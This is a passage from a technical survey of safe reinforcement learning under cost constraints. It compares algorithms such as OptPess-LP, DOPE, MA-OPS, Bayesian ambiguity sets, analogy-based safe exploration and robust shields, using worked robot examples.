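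$$C(\pi,p)-C(\pi,\hat p)=\mathbb E_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\big(p_h-\hat p_h\big)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,J_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

The cost-to-go $J_{h+1}$ is at most $H$ and the absolute errors in the probabilities add up to at most $S\beta$, so the inner sum is at most $HS\beta$. This yields the value-difference inequality

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,p)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(c_h+HS\beta_h\big)\Big].$$

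The right side is the same policy's cost in the nominal model after adding $HS\beta$ to the cost of each step. Since $c_h\le\hat c_h+\beta_h$, it is at most the cost computed with $\tilde c$. So a policy that meets the budget in the nominal model with inflated costs also meets it under every model in the set.

Inflating the costs also makes the optimisation much easier, because it leaves only one transition model and the problem becomes an ordinary constrained MDP. The agent can solve this exactly as a linear programme whose size grows with $SAH$. A worst-case constraint can instead create a duality gap and give policies with memory an advantage, as the examples of Ma and colleagues and of Ganguly and Ghosh showed.

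Before each run, OptPess-LP computes the baseline's inflated cost. If this is at least $(B+c_0)/2$, halfway between the baseline's true cost $c_0$ and the budget $B$, the agent runs the baseline. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose inflated cost is at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the budget.

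### A million runs are not enough

Take $H=S=10$, $A=5$, $K=10^6$ and $\delta=0.05$. Then $Z$ is 28.1 and the inflation is $101\sqrt{28.1/n}$. To bring it down to 0.01 per step, the agent needs

$$n=28.1\cdot\Big(\frac{101}{0.01}\Big)^2\approx 2.9\text{ billion}$$

visits to a pair at the same step of the run. In a million runs it can make at most a million. The inflation is then still 0.54 per step, or 5.4 per run, although the true cost of a run is at most 10.

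Suppose the budget is 5 and the baseline's cost is 1. The agent may leave the baseline once the inflation has fallen to about 2 per run. This takes nearly eight million runs even if the baseline passes through the same pairs every time, so an agent with only a million runs would never try anything else.

Most of this comes from adding up ten separate intervals. They can be replaced with the L1 radius from Weissman's bound, made valid for all million possible counts. Because the greedy shift moves only half the L1 distance, the inflation then drops from $535/\sqrt n$ to about $44/\sqrt n$, and the safety proof stays the same. The inflation reaches 0.01 after about 20 million visits, and the agent can leave the baseline after about 50,000 runs.

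The inflation has no upper limit, so it is especially strict for pairs the agent has never tried. OptPess-LP sets $n$ to 1 for such a pair, which gives an inflation of 535 for a single step. With a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, the agent may reach the pair in fewer than one run in a hundred, even if it knows everything else exactly. Under the robust Bellman equation, the cost of such a run would never exceed 10, so the agent could reach the pair in four runs out of nine. Capping the inflation would therefore help most in rarely visited states.

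### Why a small margin is expensive

The reward that OptPess-LP loses over $K$ runs, compared with always running the best admissible policy, is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{d}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(d,d^2)},\qquad d=B-c_0,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the baseline's margin, the part of the budget that it leaves unused. A baseline that is only just safe makes both terms large.

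The first term has the factor $1/d$ because inflated costs can rule out the best policy. Suppose the inflation raises that policy's cost by $x$, to at most $B+x$. By the time the agent leaves the baseline, the baseline's inflated cost is at most $B-d/2$. The agent can choose at the start of each run between the best policy, with probability $w$, and the baseline. The mixture is admissible if

$$w\,(B+x)+(1-w)\Big(B-\frac d2\Big)\le B,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w\le\frac{d}{d+2x}.$$

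With $x=1$, the agent can run the best policy in two runs out of three if the margin $d$ is 4, but in only one run out of 21 if it is 0.1. When $x$ is small compared with $d$, the share of baseline runs is about $2x/d$, so halving the margin roughly doubles the loss.

The second term comes from the initial runs, when the agent follows only the baseline. This period lasts until the inflation falls to about half the margin. The inflation shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving a small margin makes the period four times as long.

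To keep the agent exploring despite the inflated costs, OptPess-LP adds a reward bonus that also grows with $1/d$. In the example with a margin of 4, the bonus is $1{,}111\,\beta$, which is still 5.9 per step after a million visits. True rewards are at most 1, so the bonus still outweighs most of what the agent has learned about them.

The agent needs only an upper bound on the baseline's cost that is below the budget, not the exact cost. If it has no such bound, Liu and colleagues suggest running the baseline until the average cost is clearly below the budget. This assumes that the baseline is safe. Their printed stopping rule is too optimistic because it allows an error of order $1/\sqrt{H}$ in a total that can range from 0 to $H$. With $H = 10$, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, it would stop after at most two runs. The same kind of rule based on Hoeffding's inequality would take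 up to about 880 runs.

### DOPE: optimism about the model as well

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the baseline for long periods. The paper's own algorithm, also called DOPE, keeps the inflated costs and the reward bonus, but also lets the agent choose the transition model from the set, as OptCMDP does. The agent looks for the policy and model with the highest optimistic reward, among pairs where the policy's inflated cost under that model is at most $B$. This allows more policies than checking the cost under the nominal model, so the agent can explore more.

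It may seem unsafe to check the constraint under a model chosen for its high reward. DOPE stays safe because the inflation covers the difference between any two models in the set. Let $\beta(s')$ be the half-width of the interval for next state $s'$. The chosen model $q$ and the true model $p^*$ both lie within these intervals, so their L1 distance at a pair is at most $2\sum_{s'}\beta(s')$. Turning one distribution into the other moves half that much probability, and the cost-to-go changes by at most $H$. By the value-difference identity,

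$$C(\pi,p^*)-C(\pi,q)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{q,\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}H\sum_{s'}\beta_h(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

DOPE adds this amount to the costs, and a term for the error in the costs themselves. If the inflated cost under $q$ is within the budget, the true cost under $p^*$ is too.

DOPE also uses Bernstein intervals, which are narrow for transitions that almost always or almost never happen. In the ten-state example, reducing the inflation to 0.01 takes about 900 million visits if all next states are equally likely, but only two million if the action always leads to the same state. OptPess-LP would need 2.9 billion in both cases.

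DOPE uses the baseline for a fixed number of runs, of order $S^2AH^4/d^2$, then solves its optimisation problem before each later run. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out a gap in the proof that this problem always has a solution. A Bernstein interval can widen after a new visit, for example when the agent sees a rare outcome for the first time, so a constraint that the baseline had met can become too strict again. They repair the proof with a wider bound that depends only on the visit count. In practice, an agent can also return to the baseline whenever the problem has no solution.

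Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms over 20 random repetitions. In one task, the agent could move around a circle of three states at no cost or stay put at a cost of 1, with a budget of 3 for six steps. In another, a wireless station had to keep a device's media buffer from running empty. The station's fast service delivered a packet with probability 0.9 per step and its slow service with probability 0.1, and it could use the fast service for up to five of the ten steps on average. The baseline policies were the best ones possible with a fifth of the budget.

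OptCMDP exceeded the budget in both tasks, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never did. After the initial period, the growth in DOPE's losses slowed to the expected $\sqrt K$ pattern. In the streaming task, OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a constant rate. Baseline policies that used more of the budget reduced DOPE's losses only slightly. The first task also included AlwaysSafe, a 2021 method by Simão and colleagues. It needs a model whose safety-relevant part can be separated from the rest, and it has no bound on lost reward. It kept to the budget but did not reach the $\sqrt K$ pattern within the test.

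### A tighter bound on the cost-to-go

DOPE assumes that an error in the transition probabilities can change the cost-to-go by as much as $H$ at every step. Yu and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic over a whole run. Their algorithm, DOPE+, replaces this maximum with a variance.

The errors in a distribution add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from the cost-to-go does not change the inner sum in the value-difference identity. Let $q$ be the chosen model and $\mu$ the average cost-to-go under $q$. Then

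$$\sum_{s'}(p^*-q)(s')\,J(s')=\sum_{s'}(p^*-q)(s')\,\big(J(s')-\mu\big).$$

The error in a Bernstein interval is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{q(s')/n}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most of order $\sqrt{S\,\mathrm{Var}(J)/n}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(J)$ is the variance of the next state's cost-to-go. This variance can be as large as $H^2$ at a single step, so bounding each step separately gives a total of $H^3$ over $H$ steps. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the variances is at most $2H^2$, because they are parts of the variance of the run's total cost, and that cost is at most $H$. The tighter bound saves a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the inflation and in the bound on lost reward.

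The table gives the leading terms of the bounds, without logarithmic factors. The example again uses $H=S=10$, $A=5$, a million runs and a margin of 4, and the total reward is at most ten million.

| Algorithm | Bound on lost reward | In the example, without constants | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 2.2 million | Same bound as for reward |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/d$ | 17.7 million | None |
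| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | 5.6 million | None |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | 1.8 million | None |

When the margin is a fixed share of $H$, the bound for DOPE+ grows with $H^{1.5}$, which is the best possible dependence on the length of a run. The bound for OptPess-LP is larger than all the reward there is to lose. The constants also matter for DOPE+, whose inflation includes a term of

$$\frac{10^4H^2S^2}{n}\Big(\ln\frac{HSAK}{\delta}\Big)^2.$$

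Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ on a version of the three-state task with 30 steps per run. It lost less reward than DOPE over 200,000 runs, and neither exceeded the budget. With the constants from the theorem, however, this term alone would still be above 100,000 per step after 200,000 visits, while a whole run can cost at most 30, so the experiment almost certainly used smaller constants. The result supports the idea behind the tighter inflation, but the proof of safety does not cover an inflation with smaller constants.

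### Finding a safer baseline first

OptPess-LP and both versions of DOPE still depend on the margin of their starting baseline, even if the agent discovers much safer policies along the way. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, October 2026) removed this dependence from the leading term. In its problem, the rewards may change arbitrarily from run to run, while the transition model and the cost distribution stay the same.

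They build on S-OPS, an algorithm that Stradi and colleagues introduced in 2025. S-OPS needs no initial period with only the baseline. It computes an upper limit $u$ on the cost of a new policy, and if $u$ exceeds the budget, it decides at random before each run whether to use the baseline or the new policy. The probability of using the baseline is

$$\lambda=\frac{u-B}{u-c_0},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \lambda c_0+(1-\lambda)u=B.$$

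The limit $u$ never exceeds the length of the run, so with ten steps, a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, $\lambda$ is at most 5/9. From the first run onward, the agent can try a policy it knows nothing about in four out of nine runs.

This follows from limiting the average cost. If the new policy does cost 10, the agent incurs twice its budget in those runs and stays under budget in the others. When the budget is a small collision probability, the same rule is much stricter. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.05 and a road known to cost at most 0.03. It may then take an untested route in about one run out of 50. If that route always ends in a collision, it alone causes about one collision every 50 runs, which the constraint allows.

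The baseline's margin determines how often the agent can explore. With a budget of 5 and a baseline cost of 4.9, it can try an unknown policy in only 2 per cent of runs instead of 44 per cent. The new algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by searching for a safer baseline. Let $\zeta$ be the largest margin that any policy has. After a number of runs of order $1/(d\zeta)$, MA-OPS has found a policy with a margin of at least $\zeta/2$, without exceeding the budget on the way. It then uses this policy as the baseline for S-OPS. The lost reward is of order

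$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac1{d\zeta},$$

leaving out logarithms and the dependence on states, actions and run length. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can have a better dependence on $K$, $d$ and $\zeta$. They also show that S-OPS alone loses reward of order $\sqrt K/d$, where the earlier analysis had $\sqrt K/d^2$ for small margins.

Suppose the first baseline has a margin of 0.1, some other policy has a margin of 4, and the agent makes a million runs. The expression for S-OPS is then 10,000 and the one for MA-OPS is about 250. The designer can therefore start with a policy barely within the budget, as long as much safer ones exist. The agent still needs an upper bound on the first policy's cost.

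### Starting without a safe policy

If the agent knows no safe policy, nobody can guarantee that its first run will stay within the budget. Liu and colleagues therefore aim for a total excess over the budget that stops growing with the number of runs. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, takes as input a cost $c_0$ that some policy achieves, but it does not need the policy itself.

The algorithm underestimates the costs so that the agent explores, but it also lowers the budget by an amount $\varepsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$ over the runs $k$. A Lagrange multiplier steers the policies towards this reduced budget. The first policies may exceed the true budget, but the reduction lowers the cost of later policies, which offsets part of the earlier excess. The bound covers only the net total, so it allows individual policies to exceed the budget as long as others stay below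 it.

The net total is bounded, but the bound can be very large because it grows with the number of runs before $\varepsilon_k$ falls to half the margin $B-c_0$. With $H=S=10$, $A=5$, $\delta=0.05$ and a margin of 4, that takes about 12 billion runs. Until then, the bound is higher than the excess from incurring the maximum cost at every step, so it gives no useful guarantee for a physical robot.

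*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that an agent allowed to exceed the budget while learning can find a final policy with no violation in on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ runs. This matches a lower bound that holds even for agents that can query a simulator at any state. If the final policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough, the same as without any constraint. In the example, with $\zeta=4$ and $\varepsilon=1$, these expressions are about 310,000 and 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

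To return a policy with no violation, the algorithm also underestimates costs and lowers the budget slightly, by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. In the example, this changes the budget from 5 to 4.8. The agent needs $\zeta$ as an input for this step. The policies it runs during learning can exceed the budget, and it returns one of them at random. Averaged over this random choice, the expected cost is within the budget, but the selected policy may be an early one that exceeds it. Anyone deploying a single policy would have to check it separately.

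An alternative is to allow violations only while the agent looks for a safe baseline policy. Stradi and colleagues did this in 2025 with CV-OPS, which starts with no safe policy and learns one whose margin is comparable to $\zeta$, the largest available margin. According to Zuo and Stradi, its total violation is at most of order $1/\zeta^4$, however many runs follow, and runs under the limit do not offset runs over it. Halving $\zeta$ multiplies this bound by 16.

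## Shrinking the set with prior knowledge and similar states

A safe baseline policy gives the agent a policy to follow while its L1 balls are wide, but it does not narrow them. To rule out even one distribution at a state-action pair it has never tried, the agent needs other information, such as a prior distribution over transition models or data from a similar state that it knows well.

### Credible regions

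In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes how plausible each transition model is before any data, and the observations turn it into a posterior distribution. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use the posterior to set the radius of each ball. Their credible region is the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean $\bar p$ that leaves out the true distribution $p^*$ with probability below $\delta/(SA)$, given the data $D$:

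$$\psi=\min\Big\{x:\ \Pr\big(\|p^*-\bar p\|_1>x\ \big|\ D\big)<\frac{\delta}{SA}\Big\}.$$

To find this radius, the agent draws many distributions from the posterior, averages them, and sorts them by their distance from the average. It then sets the radius to contain all but a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of them. In the 100-cell warehouse this fraction is 1 in 10,000, so the agent needs well over 10,000 draws for each state-action pair.

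A common prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each possible next state. The agent updates it by adding the number of times it has seen each next state to that state's parameter. The mean probability of a next state is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

Suppose a move can take the robot to open floor, a crossing or a staircase. The prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which treats all distributions over these three cells as equally likely. If the first five visits all end on open floor, the posterior is Dirichlet(6, 1, 1), with means of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The table compares the 95 per cent credible region for this one state-action pair with the ball from Weissman's bound, assuming every visit ends on open floor.

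| Visits | Credible region: radius | Credible region: highest fall probability | Weissman ball: radius | Weissman ball: highest fall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Before the first visit, the credible region already excludes fall probabilities above 0.87 because the prior gives them little probability. After 50 visits, the region's radius is a quarter of the Weissman radius, partly because Weissman's bound must hold for every true distribution, including those hardest to estimate.

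### A set that does not have to contain the true model

A credible region is still larger than necessary. It limits the error for every possible cost-to-go at once, but the agent uses only the cost-to-go $J$ of the policy that it ends up with. It computes $J$ from the data, so once the data are given, $J$ is fixed. For the worst case to be a valid upper limit, it is enough that each pair satisfies

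$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{s'}p^*(s')J(s')\ \le\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')J(s')\ \Big|\ D\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\delta}{SA}.$$

In the example, let $J$ be 1 on the staircase and 0 elsewhere. The agent then needs an upper limit only on the probability of a fall. The posterior gives 95 per cent limits of 0.78 after no visits, 0.35 after five and 0.056 after 50, all lower than the credible region's limits. The ambiguity set could be a single distribution whose fall probability equals the upper limit. The guarantee would hold even though this set would almost certainly not contain the true distribution.

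The difficulty is that $J$ depends on the ambiguity set, and the best ambiguity set depends on $J$. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), deals with this by alternating between the two. They write it for rewards, with value functions in place of costs-to-go:

1. Start with one value function, for example that of the best policy under the average model.
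2. For each pair, build the smallest L1 ball that gives a valid lower limit for every value function collected so far. The centre of the ball can move, and a linear programme finds both centre and radius.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new policy and value function.
4. If the balls also give a valid limit for the new value function, stop. Otherwise, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

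If RSVF stops, its guarantee on the return holds with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. It may never stop, in which case the agent can use credible regions for the pairs that still fail the check.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by not building a set. At each step of the Bellman recursion, they compute the expected value of the next state under every sampled distribution and take a low percentile of the results. This recursion always converges. An agent could apply it to a policy's cost by taking a high percentile instead, and compare the result with the budget.

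Lobo and colleagues also prove that, for large samples, a credible region extends further than necessary in at least one direction, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. With the warehouse's failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per pair, this factor is 3.4 for 100 possible next states and 1.3 for five. Offsetting a factor of 3.4 would take more than eleven times as many visits.

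### How much the Bayesian methods gain

Petrik and Russell first compared the three methods on a single transition to five states with values from 1 to 5, using a uniform Dirichlet prior and 200 simulated data sets. They aimed for a guaranteed return that was too high in at most 5 per cent of cases. With Weissman balls and credible regions, it was never too high, so both sets were too cautious. RSVF met the 5 per cent target exactly and gave the tightest guarantee of the three.

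On RiverSwim, with a uniform prior over all states, credible regions were only slightly better than Weissman balls, while RSVF was much better. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, used a more informative prior in a task about controlling an invasive species. The error in the guaranteed return was almost half as large with RSVF as with credible regions. None of the guarantees failed in either task, so even RSVF was too cautious over whole runs. Russel and Petrik attribute this caution to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the sets and the rectangular worst case.

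In these comparisons, Petrik and Russell treated every transition missing from the data as impossible. This assumption gave the Weissman balls an advantage, but it would be unacceptable in a safety application.

Lobo and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. Each score is a low percentile of the return over held-out models, so higher is better.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
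|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding-based set | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Percentile recursion | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |

Much of the improvement comes from optimising the set's weights. Behzadian and colleagues measured loss as the fraction by which the guaranteed return fell short of the nominal return. In a cart-pole task with 200 states, a Bayesian set with equal weights had a loss of 0.77, against 0.78 for a set without a prior. Optimising the weights reduced the Bayesian set's loss to 0.12 but the other set's only to 0.77. In a ten-state machine-replacement task, however, the prior alone reduced the loss from 5.83 to 1.56.

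All these experiments favour the prior. In the single-transition tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true models from the prior itself, and Lobo and colleagues drew their test models from the same posterior as the training models. In their full MDP tests, Petrik and Russell gave every state the same number of samples. The results therefore show how much a suitable prior helps when data are limited, but not what happens in a rarely visited state when the prior is wrong.

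### When the prior is wrong

For any fixed transition model, the earlier guarantees ensure that the ambiguity set contains that model with probability at least $1-\delta$ over possible data sets. A Bayesian guarantee instead fixes the data and ensures that the model satisfies the limit with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, where the posterior combines the prior with how well each model fits the data.

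The guarantee is conditional on the observed data, so it remains valid even if the agent used those data to decide when to stop collecting more. Over a long learning period, however, the agent uses many sets, and the probability that at least one is wrong can exceed $\delta$.

The Bayesian guarantee can fail completely for a particular environment. If the robot always falls when it tries a certain move, the true fall probability is 1, but the credible region for zero visits only includes probabilities up to 0.87, so it is certain to exclude the true value.

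Informative priors carry a larger risk. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot expects the shortcut to be safe and chooses a Dirichlet prior with parameters 1 for a collision and 50 for a clean trip. Nine clean trips then bring the 95 per cent limit on the collision probability below the budget of 0.05, instead of the 59 needed without a prior. If the true collision probability is 0.2, nine clean trips in a row happen 13 per cent of the time, and the robot then starts taking the shortcut on every run, with a collision probability four times its budget. The probability of 59 clean trips in a row would be about two in a million.

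Even a uniform prior can be a strong assumption. With 100 possible next cells, a uniform Dirichlet prior gives each cell a mean probability of 0.01. Before the robot has moved, the 95 per cent limit on the probability of landing on the staircase is 0.03. The prior spreads probability evenly over many cells, but a real robot ends up in one of a few, so beside the staircase the prior greatly understates the risk of landing on it.

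Data can correct a wrong prior only if that prior gives the truth some probability. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses credible intervals as shrinking ambiguity sets for a controller, and its proof that the posterior converges to the true parameter relies on consistency conditions. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) starts with a fixed list of threat types at each location and drops those that become implausible as sensor data arrive. If the real threat is not on the list, more data cannot add it to the set.

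A prior can also connect different states. Behzadian and colleagues point out that hierarchical priors, in which several states share unknown parameters, can generalise even when there are far fewer observations than states. Suppose every move on the warehouse floor slips with the same unknown probability, and the robot has slipped 50 times in 1,000 moves. With a uniform prior on this probability, the 95 per cent limit is about 0.063 in every cell. If the floor really is the same everywhere, this gives a useful limit even for cells the robot has never entered.

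### Moving an interval to a similar state

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) explicitly assumes that some state-action pairs are similar, so the agent can learn from a harmless pair what would happen at a dangerous one. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, compare this to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground before crossing between two towers.

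The designer supplies two functions. An analogy $\alpha$ matches each next state of one pair with the corresponding next state of another. For two floor cells, it might match "one cell to the east" of the first with "one cell to the east" of the second. A distance $\Delta$ limits how much the two distributions can differ after this matching:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|p(s'\mid s,a)-p(\alpha(s')\mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\big|\ \le\ \Delta.$$

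If the agent knows the distribution at $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ to within a radius $\tilde\psi$, the triangle inequality gives a ball for $(s,a)$ with radius $\tilde\psi+\Delta$, centred on the matched estimate. For each pair, ASE uses the smallest radius it can get from the pair's own visits or from a similar pair. With five known next cells, 2,500 visits give a radius of 0.1. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, a similar pair with no visits gets a radius of 0.15, which would otherwise take about 1,130 visits to that pair.

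This can resolve the exploration dilemma. Suppose the delivery robot can practise on a copy of the shortcut with foam obstacles. If the copy is exact, 59 practice trips without a collision bring the limit for the real shortcut below 0.05 before the robot makes any real trips. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, the collision probabilities on the copy and the real shortcut can differ by up to 0.01, and the robot needs 74 collision-free practice trips. If $\Delta$ is 0.1 or more, no amount of practice is enough. The resulting ball is an ordinary ambiguity set, so an agent could also use it with a worst-case cost constraint.

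### Inferring what an untried action can do

ASE requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It has no cost budget, and even a small fixed probability of danger at every step would be unacceptable, because over an endless run it would lead to an accident. The agent therefore needs the exact support of each action's next-state distribution.

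To find the support from a finite number of visits, the agent has to know a number $\tau$ such that every possible transition has probability at least $\tau$. Once the transferred radius $\tilde\psi+\Delta$ is below $\tau/2$, the matched estimate has the same support as the true distribution:

- If a next state is impossible at the untried pair, its counterpart has probability at most $\Delta$, which is less than $\tau$. It must therefore be impossible too, so the agent never sees it.
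- If a next state is possible, it has probability at least $\tau$, and its counterpart has probability above $\tau/2$. The counterpart is therefore possible and must also have probability at least $\tau$. The estimate is off by less than $\tau/2$, so it cannot be zero.

Using the L1 ball for this purpose takes a lot of data. With 100 cells, five actions, $\tau=0.05$ and an exact analogy, ASE's formula requires about 290,000 visits. About 240 visits would be enough just to see every possible outcome once with the same confidence, since at most 20 outcomes can each have a probability of 0.05.

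### Growing the safe set towards the goal

The agent starts with a set of state-action pairs that the designer knows to be safe. It can also identify the pairs that are immediately dangerous, because they have negative rewards. It has to learn which other actions could lead to a state where every action is dangerous.

To expand the safe set, ASE lists the other pairs that are not immediately dangerous and whose support it has established. It then removes any pair that the agent cannot reach from the safe set, cannot return from, or that might lead to a state with no action in the safe set or on the list. Removing one pair can make another unsafe, so ASE repeats these checks until nothing changes, then adds the remaining pairs to the safe set. The agent can stay inside this larger set forever and reach any part of it.

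The requirement to return prevents the agent from getting stuck. Without it, the agent could enter a safe region but know of no safe way out. If nothing in the region were similar to the way out, the agent could never learn whether it was safe to leave.

ASE establishes safety only for the pairs it needs, because doing so for every pair would take too long. It computes an optimistic policy and lists the pairs that this policy might visit. If all of them are in the safe set, the agent follows the policy. Otherwise, ASE examines the first steps outside the safe set and possible ways back from there. If a pair among these has too wide a radius, the agent explores a similar pair inside the safe set. If this exploration cannot establish a way back, ASE marks the step as unsafe and computes a new optimistic policy.

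### The theorem and the tests

The proof relies on several assumptions beyond a correct analogy and a correct $\tau$:

- The initial set is safe, and the agent can move freely within it.
- The agent can reach every part of the safe region and return without danger.
- Travel between any two states of such a region takes a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the problem.
- For every safe step out of the current set, there is a way back on which each unknown pair resembles one inside the set, with $\Delta\le\tau/4$.

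Under these assumptions, ASE is "Safe-PAC-MDP", where PAC stands for probably approximately correct. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action, and the number of steps at which its expected reward is more than $\varepsilon$ below that of the best safe policy is at most of order

$$\frac{H\,m\,S\,A}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

where $H$ is a planning horizon and $m$ is the number of visits after which the agent stops updating a pair. Both depend on the required accuracy. For the warehouse, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the expression is about $4\times10^{20}$ steps without its constants. Roderick and colleagues say that the bound is not meant to be tight and does not reflect the benefit of directed exploration.

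They tested ASE on two small problems. In the first, the agent starts on a 7-by-7 island of safe cells, with four smaller islands around it and a line of dangerous cells in between. It can jump over the line, but 60 per cent of its moves slip to one side. It can practise these jumps safely in the middle of its own island. The second is a platform game in which the height of a jump depends on whether the agent stands on concrete, ice or sand. All the methods, including the unsafe ones, used the same analogies.

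| Method | Unsafe states reached, islands | Unsafe states reached, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE (optimistic exploration) | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy (partly random actions) | 915 | 768 |

Roderick and colleagues also tested R-Max and $\varepsilon$-greedy restricted to ASE's safe set, and a version of ASE that expanded the set in all directions. All three avoided every unsafe state, as ASE did, but took far more suboptimal steps. The safety therefore comes from the safe set and the analogies, and the directed search saves time. The analogies were exact in both problems ($\Delta=0$), so the tests do not show how ASE performs when states are only roughly similar.

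### A wrong analogy is harder to correct

Both approaches use the designer's knowledge in place of visits, as the expert action models in E4 do. A Bayesian agent needs a prior that gives realistic weight to dangerous models. ASE needs true limits on how much states differ, a correct $\tau$ and a safe place to practise, but it does not need a probability for each model.

A wrong value of $\tau$ matters when a hazard is rarer than the designer thought. If an accident has probability 0.001 and the robot stops after 240 practice visits, there is a 79 per cent chance that it will never have seen the accident and will treat it as impossible. The 290,000 visits that ASE's formula requires would almost certainly reveal the accident, so the inefficient L1 ball gives some protection against this error.

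If the designer wrongly assumes that two states behave alike, practice in one cannot reveal the error. Suppose the designer sets $\Delta=0$ for all floor cells, but one cell beside the staircase is wet, and moving alongside the stairs there causes a fall with probability 0.1. The robot practises on dry floor, never slips sideways and adds the move to its safe set. If it then makes the move 22 times in the wet cell, it falls at least once with probability 0.9.

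The two methods also respond differently to the first accident. In the shortcut example with the optimistic prior, a collision on the tenth trip raises the limit from just under 0.05 to 0.077, and the robot no longer takes the shortcut on every trip. ASE keeps the estimate with the smallest radius. After one fall, the ball from the wet cell's own few visits is still much wider than the transferred one, so ASE keeps using the transferred estimate, under which the fall was impossible. It also never removes a pair from its safe set. An implementation should therefore discard an analogy, and every safety conclusion based on it, as soon as the agent observes a next state that the analogy had ruled out.

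## Shields computed from a learned set of models

ASE's safe set excludes every action that could lead to danger, however small the probability. Few physical robots can meet that standard, so a designer may instead limit the probability that a run includes an accident. A shield enforces this limit by restricting the agent at each step to choices from which it can still meet the limit. Most earlier shields relied on known transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield from an ambiguity set. Every policy that stays within this shield meets the limit under every model in the set, so the agent can use any learning algorithm without anyone checking its policies one by one.

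### A limit on the probability of breaking a rule

The designer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about when things happen in a run. A simple example is "Never be on the staircase." A longer rule from the paper's tests requires an agent that has hit a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step. The method covers only rules that are broken at a definite moment. It excludes "Reach the charger eventually", because a robot that has not yet reached the charger may still do so.

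The probability that a run breaks the rule must be at most $p$. This is equivalent to assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and setting a budget of $p$, without discounting, so a violation after a thousand steps counts as much as an immediate one.

How close the agent is to violating the medic rule depends on both its position and the number of steps since the bomb. A 22-state automaton tracks the steps, and the method treats each combination of position and automaton state as a separate state. A grid of 225 cells therefore becomes 4,950 states.

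### The lowest risk the agent can count on

The shield needs an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the probability of a violation from state $s$ if the agent acts as safely as it can and the worst model in the set applies. In states where the run has already broken the rule, $\beta$ is 1. In all others it must satisfy

$$\beta(s)\ \ge\ \min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\beta(s').$$

This is the robust recursion with an inequality in place of the equals sign. The inequality ensures that in every state some action keeps the worst-case expected value of $\beta$ from rising, so the agent always has a permitted action. An agent that solved the recursion by starting from zero and stopped early would understate the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points this out for known transition probabilities and lists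 algorithms that approach the solution from above.

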